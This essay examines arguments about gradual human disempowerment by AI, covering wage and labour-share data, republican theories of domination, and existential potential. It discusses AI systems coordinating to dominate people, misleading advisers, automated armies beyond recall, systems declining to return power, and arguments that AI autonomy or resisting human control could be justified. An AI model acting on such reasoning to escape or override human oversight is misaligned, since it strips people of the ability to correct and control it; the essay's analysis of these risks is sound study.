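| Natural selection among AI systems | None: richer people can still lose control of AI systems | The harm to welfare, if selfish systems go on trading with people | The harm of poverty; neither the cause nor the loss |

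Only the historical version could be used to dispute a cause of disempowerment, and only against the gradual disempowerment argument. The important evidence there is that people kept finding paid work. Higher living standards aren't enough, because people could also get richer from dividends after their work had lost its value.

In his example of the aristocrats, Barnett doesn't dispute any of the causes or losses. He grants that people may lose relative power but argues that this needn't be bad for them. To answer him, Kulveit and colleagues have to show either that losing influence would eventually make people worse off or that it is bad for some other reason, such as the loss of humanity's potential.

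The ownership version has the least predictable effect. If people could direct their assets and correct mistakes, as in the world with the telescopes, they wouldn't have lost influence, and both the gradual disempowerment and the influence-seeking arguments would fail. A stipend that someone else can revoke protects people only from poverty while the payments continue.

### Whether past automation is a good guide

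Kulveit and colleagues answer the historical version by arguing that institutions have kept serving people "only because" economies, states and cultures needed human participation to thrive. If so, people's growing prosperity came partly from their usefulness, and we can't assume it will continue if AI takes that usefulness away.

AI might differ from earlier machines, which either made workers more efficient or automated narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, so people could move on to more complex work. Someone with a calculator still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means, but AI systems can increasingly do that part too.

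Kulveit and colleagues' reply gives us a reason not to extrapolate from past gains in living standards, but it isn't itself evidence that people will become poor. If a valley has had good harvests every year since its farmers dug an irrigation canal, that record is excellent evidence that the soil is fertile, but poor evidence about next year's harvest if somebody has just closed the canal. The closure doesn't prove that the harvest will fail either, because the farmers might find a well.

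The strength of the reply depends on how much people's usefulness contributed to past gains. The claim that living standards rose only because people were useful seems too strong. Average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and vaccines, clean water and antibiotics would probably have helped a great deal under many different political arrangements. Governments in rich countries also spend huge sums on pensioners whose labour they don't need.

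Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have children who work and vote, and that people cooperate with the state partly because it promises to look after them when they are old. That is plausible, but it makes their claim hard to test. Every large society so far has needed most of its adults, so nobody can compare living standards with those in a large society that didn't. Oil states come closest to such a society, but they are better evidence about political influence than about poverty.

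Being useful also hasn't always made people richer quickly. British factories needed huge numbers of workers in the early nineteenth century, yet for several decades real wages grew much more slowly than output per worker. The later gains may have required workers to be useful, but they probably also required unions, votes or a shortage of labour.

The argument needs only the weaker claim, though, that people's usefulness was one important reason why institutions shared the gains from technology. If so, the past two centuries are a less reliable guide to a world where people are no longer useful. A sceptic would then have to say what else will lead institutions to share the gains, and could reasonably suggest elections, property rights or the low cost of keeping everyone comfortable.

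Barnett gives an independent reason for caution. For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, better farming mostly led to more people instead of richer people, because land was scarce and innovation was slow. Wages began to rise durably only after innovation overtook population growth. Developers could add AGI workers far faster than parents can raise children, so growth in the number of workers may outpace innovation again. Anyone defending the historical version has to address both Barnett's concern about what markets would pay people for their work and Kulveit and colleagues' concern about why institutions serve people in the first place.

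Rising wages during the spread of AI wouldn't rule out later disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Suppose making a film involves ten tasks and AI can do nine of them almost for free. Studios can now make far more films, but each film still needs a person for the tenth task, so studios compete for those people and pay them more. When AI can do the tenth task too, pay falls to roughly what it costs to run the AI system, and people lose their jobs.

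This is only a model, and the tenth task may turn out to be something people always want from other people, such as Friedman's examples of child-rearing and back rubs. But the model shows that past and even future wage growth is compatible with the cause that the gradual disempowerment argument relies on.

### Against inevitable poverty

Rising living standards refute the claim that automation must make people poor. Machines have taken over most of the work that people did in 1800, and people on average now live longer and have much more. Anyone who predicts that AI will be different has to explain why, as Barnett and Kulveit et al. try to do.

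The reply also refutes the common argument that people will lose their jobs and therefore go hungry, which ignores every other source of income. Children, retirees and heirs already live without wages, some of them very well. Barnett's 1 in 3 chance of a wage collapse is therefore not a 1 in 3 chance of mass starvation, though his essay mentions people being unable to afford food so often that a careless reader could confuse the two.

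Growth also makes poverty cheaper to prevent. If keeping everyone at the original standard of living takes all of an output of 100, it takes a tenth of an output of 1,000 and a hundredth of an output of 10,000. A few generous owners or a modest tax could pay for that. This holds only if the cost of people's needs doesn't rise along with output, and the cost of food and housing may rise if data centres compete for the same land and energy.

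Many defenders of structural arguments can accept all this, because they already allow that people may get richer while losing influence. The reply is stronger against Critch's ending and absolute disempowerment, where it shows that neither outcome is inevitable. To show that they are unlikely, a sceptic would also have to argue that people could keep their assets or transfers once they had little power. Past rises in income don't establish this, because the people whose incomes rose were still useful.

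### What the data measure

Welfare is the easiest of the four senses to measure. The best evidence includes inflation-adjusted consumption, especially among people with middle and low incomes, along with life expectancy, health and surveys of how people feel about their lives. Wages are a poorer measure because people also live on pensions, dividends and transfers. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that American hourly wages rose 3% over the previous year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than before. That is a small setback for workers, and one year is far too short to reveal a trend in welfare.

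Labour's share of income and the employment rate are more useful measures of economic relevance. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the share of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In *A new low for American workers* (2026), Crosby notes that the share was 63.9% in early 2000 and still 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Corporate profits, meanwhile, rose 9% in the second quarter.

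A different measure, from the Commerce Department, covers income in the whole economy. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income. This share can't be compared directly with the roughly 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century, because the two figures define income and workers' pay differently. But the decline within the Commerce Department's series is real, and it casts doubt on how stable labour's share has been.

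AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but the decline since 2000 began long before companies had AI systems that could do much office work. The usual explanations include globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The figures alone don't show how much each matters.

Labour's share is also an imperfect measure of how much employers need people. Suppose a worker produces $100 of goods an hour and earns $60. Better software then helps her produce $120, and her pay rises to $63. Her share has fallen from 60% to 52.5%, but she is richer and her employer would lose more if she left. A more direct measure would be how much output would fall if people stopped working. In 2026, most of the economy would still stop within days.

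The employment figures are consistent with this. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which collects the Bureau's data, reports that 59.3% of American adults had a job in November and that the unemployment rate was 4.0%. Firms and public bodies cut 6,000 jobs that month, a tiny number for such a large economy. Rainey adds that manufacturers hired 13,000 people, helped by investment in AI, so for now AI is also creating demand for some kinds of work.

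Low unemployment can hide people who have stopped looking for work. The American labour force shrank by a million over the year, and the unemployment rate fell in November partly because thousands of people left the labour force. Rainey quotes one economist, Carl Weinberg, who thinks firms can't find enough workers. Others might suspect that people have given up because nobody will hire them. If Weinberg is right, workers are still in high demand. Data on job vacancies and on why people left would help to show which explanation is right.

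These statistics don't measure influence or control. People had lost their economic relevance in all three imaginary worlds, but had lost most of their influence in only two. People could also lose their influence while keeping their economic relevance, for example in a country with full employment and rising wages whose voters could no longer change anything.

Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures that come closer. For the economy, they would track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also measure AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. For culture, they would compare the human and AI shares of the most widely consumed content, and study how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. For politics, they suggest looking at the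 complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Most of these would measure how much people delegate, which is only part of the problem. People might let AI systems make 99% of decisions about telescopes in the world where they direct their assets, and the advisers who mislead people in the second world might make the same share. Complex laws are also an uncertain sign, since tax codes were hard to understand long before anyone used AI to write them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often lack an external reference point for judging how well a system serves people. They list as an open question how to tell when AI helps people and when it displaces their influence.

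The measure of democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring influence directly. Researchers could check whether policy changes after voters change their minds, and whether this link weakens as governments rely more on AI. To measure control, they would need to test what happens when people try to overrule an AI system. A company's board could reverse a sample of its AI system's decisions each year, and independent inspectors could record whether the company changed course and what each reversal cost. If boards stopped reversing decisions because every reversal was ruinously expensive, people would be losing control even if profits, wages and household spending were at record highs.

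## Whether losing influence harms people who stay well off

Suppose the inspectors report that boards and voters can no longer reverse anything important. A sceptic could accept this and still ask why it is a catastrophe, since Marta has her flat, her cello and an income that goes up every year.

Defenders of structural arguments can answer that well-off people's comfort might not last, that depending on someone else's goodwill is bad even if the comfort lasts, or that humanity has lost the chance of a better future. An objection to one of these answers may not apply to the others.

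### Comfort that someone else can withdraw

Suppose whoever pays Marta's dividend has a 1% chance of stopping each year. The payments then have about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, they have a 90% chance of lasting a hundred years, but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand.

People with influence face such risks too, but they have some means of recovering. If a society has a 1% chance of losing its prosperity in any good year, and takes ten years on average to regain it, it will be prosperous about 91% of the time in the long run. If it had no way to regain its prosperity, the first loss would be permanent.

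Barnett replies that nearly everyone already depends on others in this way. Any one person is far weaker than the rest of humanity, which could easily kill them or take everything they own. Yet most people don't live in fear of this, because they belong to a society whose laws protect them. Barnett thinks laws could likewise protect humans from AI systems that were collectively much more powerful.

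One reader asked him whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. The comparison is a little unfair, since people will write the first laws that govern AI systems and can train the systems to obey them. But it raises the important question of why the stronger side would keep obeying the law.

In a similar debate in political philosophy, Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. If so, each of us already depends on the people as a whole, and Marta's dependence on AI systems would differ only in who the stronger party is.

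Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together, though none could do it alone. But two neighbours who wanted to attack her couldn't act as a team unless each knew what the other wanted and they had a plan they could both follow. In a healthy society, even asking a neighbour to join an attack is risky, so the jogger has little to fear from random pairs of neighbours.

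Their other example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. A Black customer comes in, and every white customer knows that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will help throw him out. The white customers can act together at any moment, so they dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee.

The individual in Barnett's analogy is safe partly because the rest of humanity is more like the neighbours than the café customers. AI systems might be more like the customers. Thousands of copies of one model could have similar goals, know that they did, and agree on a plan within seconds. Systems built by rival companies might find it harder to coordinate and might want courts to enforce their contracts with each other. But the stronger side can need the rule of law for itself without extending it to everyone. Southern courts, for example, enforced contracts between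 white businessmen while giving Black citizens very little protection.

People might protect themselves by threatening to resist. Lovett and Pettit think this works when everyone knows that others would support a protester. They doubt that it works where the government intimidates people, or where people are too comfortable and indifferent to resist. Marta's neighbours might well fall into the second group.

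In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, but thought this was because they needed those citizens. Davidson answered that keeping everyone alive would be very cheap, even if each person could have up to eight children. Another participant suspected that rulers would find something they liked better than supporting humans as they are now. They might make everyone upload (turn their minds into software) to save money, or run a simulation that replays humanity's greatest achievements and best days. People without influence wouldn't get to decide whether strange arrangements like these counted as looking after them.

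This dispute is about what will happen, and evidence could help to settle it.

### A kind master and a trusted doctor

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it is a mistake to worry only about whether people will stay comfortable. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he responds to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. On this view, domination (being subject to someone's illegitimate power, whether or not they use it) wrongs people even if nobody ever mistreats them.

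The usual test case is an enslaved worker with a kind master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the worker gradually learns to read his master's moods and so gets into trouble less often. He is better off, but it would be odd to say that he is becoming freer. A law limiting what the master could do to him would make him freer, even if the master had never intended to do what the law forbids.

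The example is an imperfect test because real masters died, went bankrupt and sold people. Someone who thinks the worker is in a bad position may be thinking of those risks, which belong under insecurity. To remove them, we have to imagine a master who will live forever and never change his mind. Many people would still find something wrong with the arrangement, but they might be less sure how wrong it was.

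Sparrow considers an AI system that is certain never to want to harm us. He admits that this case pushes the republican tradition he draws on, in which freedom means having no master, to its limits. But he thinks the system would still dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. In his view, we would be free only if it couldn't act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligent system.

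Now suppose Marta needs an operation. While she is under anaesthetic, the surgeon can do almost anything to her, and she wouldn't understand most of it even if she were awake. Yet few people would say he dominates her. She agreed to the operation and could have chosen another surgeon. His colleagues are watching, and she can complain or sue if he does something he shouldn't.

Republicans can explain the difference because they object only to arbitrary, or uncontrolled, power. Some hold that reliable rules are enough to control power, while others say the people subject to it must control it. The encyclopedia retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them without a day's notice, even if she pleads. Bob can then refuse her a drink, but his power isn't arbitrary because he answers to her for how he uses it.

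Marta doesn't need perfect protection from the surgeon either. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, asks for enough security for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms can sometimes provide that security where the law doesn't.

If the same surgeon and Marta were on a remote island, with no courts, no colleagues and no ship home, she would have a good reason to please him. He would be as skilful and kind as before, but his position would be much closer to the kind master's. So relying on AI systems for important decisions isn't domination in itself, but it becomes domination if people can no longer dismiss the systems, overrule them or hold them to account.

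Because domination requires a dominator, this answer doesn't apply to an economy that nobody controls. Pettit also requires a dominator to know that it has the power to interfere. Lovett and Pettit say that social structures dominate only in a derived sense, by helping some people to dominate others.

Pettit contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or having a lower rank than someone else. Kolodny holds that this relation can exist only between natural persons. On his view, Marta couldn't be subordinate to an AI system, but she could be subordinate to the people who owned it.

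Even where there is a dominator, domination may not be all that bad. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's reasoning would also give us a reason to hope there is no God, however good, since we couldn't overrule or remove one. Luck then describes two futures in which people become so decadent that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one, a friendly AI system can't act against human interests, and the attack goes ahead. In the other, the system can, and it stops the attack. The system dominates people only in the second future, which is clearly the better one.

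Luck also mentions parents, who have a good deal of unchecked power over their children and probably should. The reply in the encyclopedia to such examples is that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Laws that gave children rights reduced their parents' arbitrary power and made family life better. This seems right, and it applies to Luck's futures too. We can be glad that the system stopped the attack and still think its power over us is bad.

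Luck isn't confident that a real AI system would be the right kind of dominator. But the examples show that other goods can outweigh freedom from domination, and republicans haven't settled how much weight that freedom should have. Most people in history have lived under rulers they couldn't remove. That was a serious wrong, but few would compare it with human extinction. To call lost influence a catastrophe on that scale, we need to address how long the loss would last or what it would prevent.

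### The future people could have had

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord provide such an argument. Bales quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risks, which includes events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. Ord likewise treats extinction as one of several threats to humanity's long-term future.

Suppose people could have built a civilisation that lasted a million years and gave everyone a far better life than Marta's. Instead, they build one that lasts as long but in which everyone lives about as well as Marta. Nobody is badly off, and perhaps nobody notices that anything is missing, but the loss is enormous compared with what was possible.

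A sceptic might object that this loss harms no one, because the people who would have lived in the better civilisation never exist and Marta may be no worse off. Some philosophers think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so they may not consider the loss a catastrophe. Others find it obvious that a world full of wonderful lives is better than a world of comfortable ones, even if different people live in each.

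"Potential" is also ambiguous. It might mean the good things that could happen in the future, which a benevolent AI system could bring about without consulting anyone. Or it might include people working out for themselves what future they want. Davidson raises the second possibility when he tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment. Someone's vision of a good future might involve real people deliberating together. AI systems could simulate the discussion and carry out its conclusions, but this might miss most of the value if it matters that real people take part.

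Losing influence could be harder to prevent if people stay well off. Davidson notes that if powerful people expect to survive and live well, they have little selfish reason to stop AI systems from wasting the rest of the universe. He also thinks AI advisers are more likely to give too little warning of a much worse future than of a disaster that would kill everyone.

### Low influence now and permanent loss

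Marta's lack of influence over her government isn't enough to show that humanity has lost its potential, because people might regain their influence later. Sienicki and Sienicki keep these questions apart in their October 2026 analysis by using two quantities. *H* stands for how much meaningful influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, given some hazardous process *F*:

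Q = P(no permanent loss of influence | F)

People's present influence can differ greatly from their future influence. In 1943, under German occupation, Danes had little influence over how their country was run, but they regained it in 1945. Conversely, citizens of a democracy could have plenty of influence today but be about to lose it because their government is handing its army to AI systems that nobody will be able to switch off.

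Sienicki and Sienicki don't offer a way to measure *H*, and they leave open how to count influence that is unequally shared. They also point out that going a long time without influence doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. If people have had no influence for a century, we still need to know why they couldn't regain it in the next one.

The distinction also affects estimates of existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability into outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale disaster and outcomes that don't. If these had probabilities of 4% and 3%, for example, someone who considered only disasters would put the total risk at 4% instead of 7%. Marta's comfortable world would belong to the omitted 3%, but only if nobody could ever restore people's influence.

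*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* attributes the loss of influence to declining skills, but that may not be enough to make the loss permanent, because people can sometimes relearn skills. A stronger argument would identify something that keeps people from regaining their influence, such as an automated army that doesn't take orders from anyone they can replace.

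Permanent powerlessness is also in some tension with permanent comfort. If the systems in charge care enough about people to look after them forever, people could ask for their influence back. The systems might refuse because they expect people to misuse it. But people could learn to use it well, so a defender of the argument has to explain why the systems would never agree to return it.

### Letting aligned AI decide

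Davidson thinks the systems would often be right to doubt us, and he compares keeping humans in charge with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If AI systems were well aligned, he thinks failing to hand decisions to them might be a grave mistake. He cares whether the decisions are good for people or are what those people would have wanted.

Delegation could also give people more effective control. Suppose voters in Marta's town want a clean river. For thirty years they elect councillors who promise one and fail to deliver it. An aligned AI system then finds the source of the pollution, drafts a workable rule and cleans the river in two years. If the voters can still change the goal or replace the system, they have lost nothing and finally get what they voted for. Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests.

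Kulveit replied that Davidson needs to say whom the systems are aligned with. If the American government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they have no real power to change. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee the first problem and adjust the systems' goals. He also asked why systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its people.

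Davidson's questions are fair, but officials would have to notice the problem while they could still fix it. Another participant pointed out that leaders regularly choose bad advisers even now.

Kulveit also objects to treating people's wants as fixed. Culture largely shapes what people want, so AI systems that produced most of it might change those wants and then satisfy the new ones. If the town's voters came to prefer videos of a clean river to the river itself, a system that gave them more videos would be doing what they asked. Davidson answers that humans would own the systems that make culture, though this helps the voters only if the owners want what is good for the voters.

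The case for delegation is strongest when people can take the decisions back, but they may sometimes have good reasons to limit their ability to do so. Andrea makes Bob wait a day before returning her keys because she doesn't trust what she might want tonight. Davidson notes that countries might be able to make strong commitments to one another only by handing full military power to AI. If one country could take back its army at once, the others would have less reason to trust the deal. A reasonable compromise might be to let people reverse a decision after a year's notice, so that they give up some control in the short run but keep their influence over the long run.

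### If AI systems matter too

Barnett suggests a different reason why a loss of human influence needn't be a catastrophe, which is that AI systems might matter morally. The line between biological and silicon minds seems arbitrary to him, and he finds a line between minds that can feel and minds that can't more plausible. He compares AI systems with children, whom we allow to grow up and pursue their own goals as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully.

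If AI systems do have interests, human control might harm them. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) starts from a modern version of Aristotle's ethics, in which highly intelligent agents flourish only if they can take on complex projects of their own. To do that, they need some willingness to choose those projects and resist arbitrary interference. On this view, the traits that would help AI systems flourish would also make them harder to control. Sparrow likewise finds a deep tension between AI systems' freedom and ours.

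Bostrom's definition fits Barnett's argument well because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, not only to humans. If AI systems lived wonderful lives across the galaxy, they might largely fulfill the potential described in that definition. Sienicki and Sienicki also acknowledge that someone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's future would have to classify some outcomes differently.

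But nobody knows whether AI systems will be able to feel anything. If they can't, the galaxy might fill up with factories that benefit nobody. Even if AI systems do matter morally, it doesn't follow that people should end up powerless. If both groups have interests that count, the natural conclusion is that they should share power, just as parents usually keep the vote when their children get it. Barnett's argument is a reason to accept a smaller human share of influence, but a much weaker reason to accept a share close to zero.

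### If the comfort were guaranteed for ever

Suppose now that something guarantees Marta and everyone after her a long, healthy and pleasant life. The objection that they are insecure no longer applies, because nobody can take that life away. So someone who objects to losing influence only because it makes people insecure is making a prediction about welfare. Sceptics can contest that prediction with evidence about how long states keep promises to people who can't enforce them, and about whether AI systems follow rules when breaking them would be advantageous.

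Whether people are still dominated depends on what secures the guarantee. If it depends on an AI system's unfailing kindness, people are like the worker with the immortal master, and on Sparrow's view they are still wronged. If it depends on a limit that no person or system can remove, nobody has the power to take away Marta's food or her flat. But someone might still have uncontrolled power over where she lives or whom she meets, and Pettit counts these among the choices a free person must be able to make securely.

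If potential includes people's chance to choose their own future, then losing influence is still a loss of potential, even when people are guaranteed pleasant lives. If potential means only good outcomes, the guarantee leaves open how much better the future could have been. Answering that requires another forecast, about what the systems in charge would do with everything people don't need. This forecast is harder to test than one about incomes because most of the relevant events are so far away.

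A guarantee of welfare may also have to include more than income and health care. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) finds that people who leave work voluntarily may have much higher wellbeing than people who have to leave, even when their material circumstances are the same. It concludes that policies which meet only material needs are unlikely to be enough. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) defines a "non-fungible autonomy right" as one whose contribution to a person's welfare no amount of goods can replace. If people have such rights, a larger dividend can't make up for losing them.

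The evidence about leaving work is relevant to Marta, who may not have chosen to stop working as a bookkeeper. But it is about control over one's own life, and someone who retires by choice has no more say over the government than someone who loses her job. To guarantee Marta's welfare, the systems in charge might have to let her decide when to stop working and what to do afterwards, but they wouldn't have to give her or anyone else a say in what happens to the rest of the galaxy.
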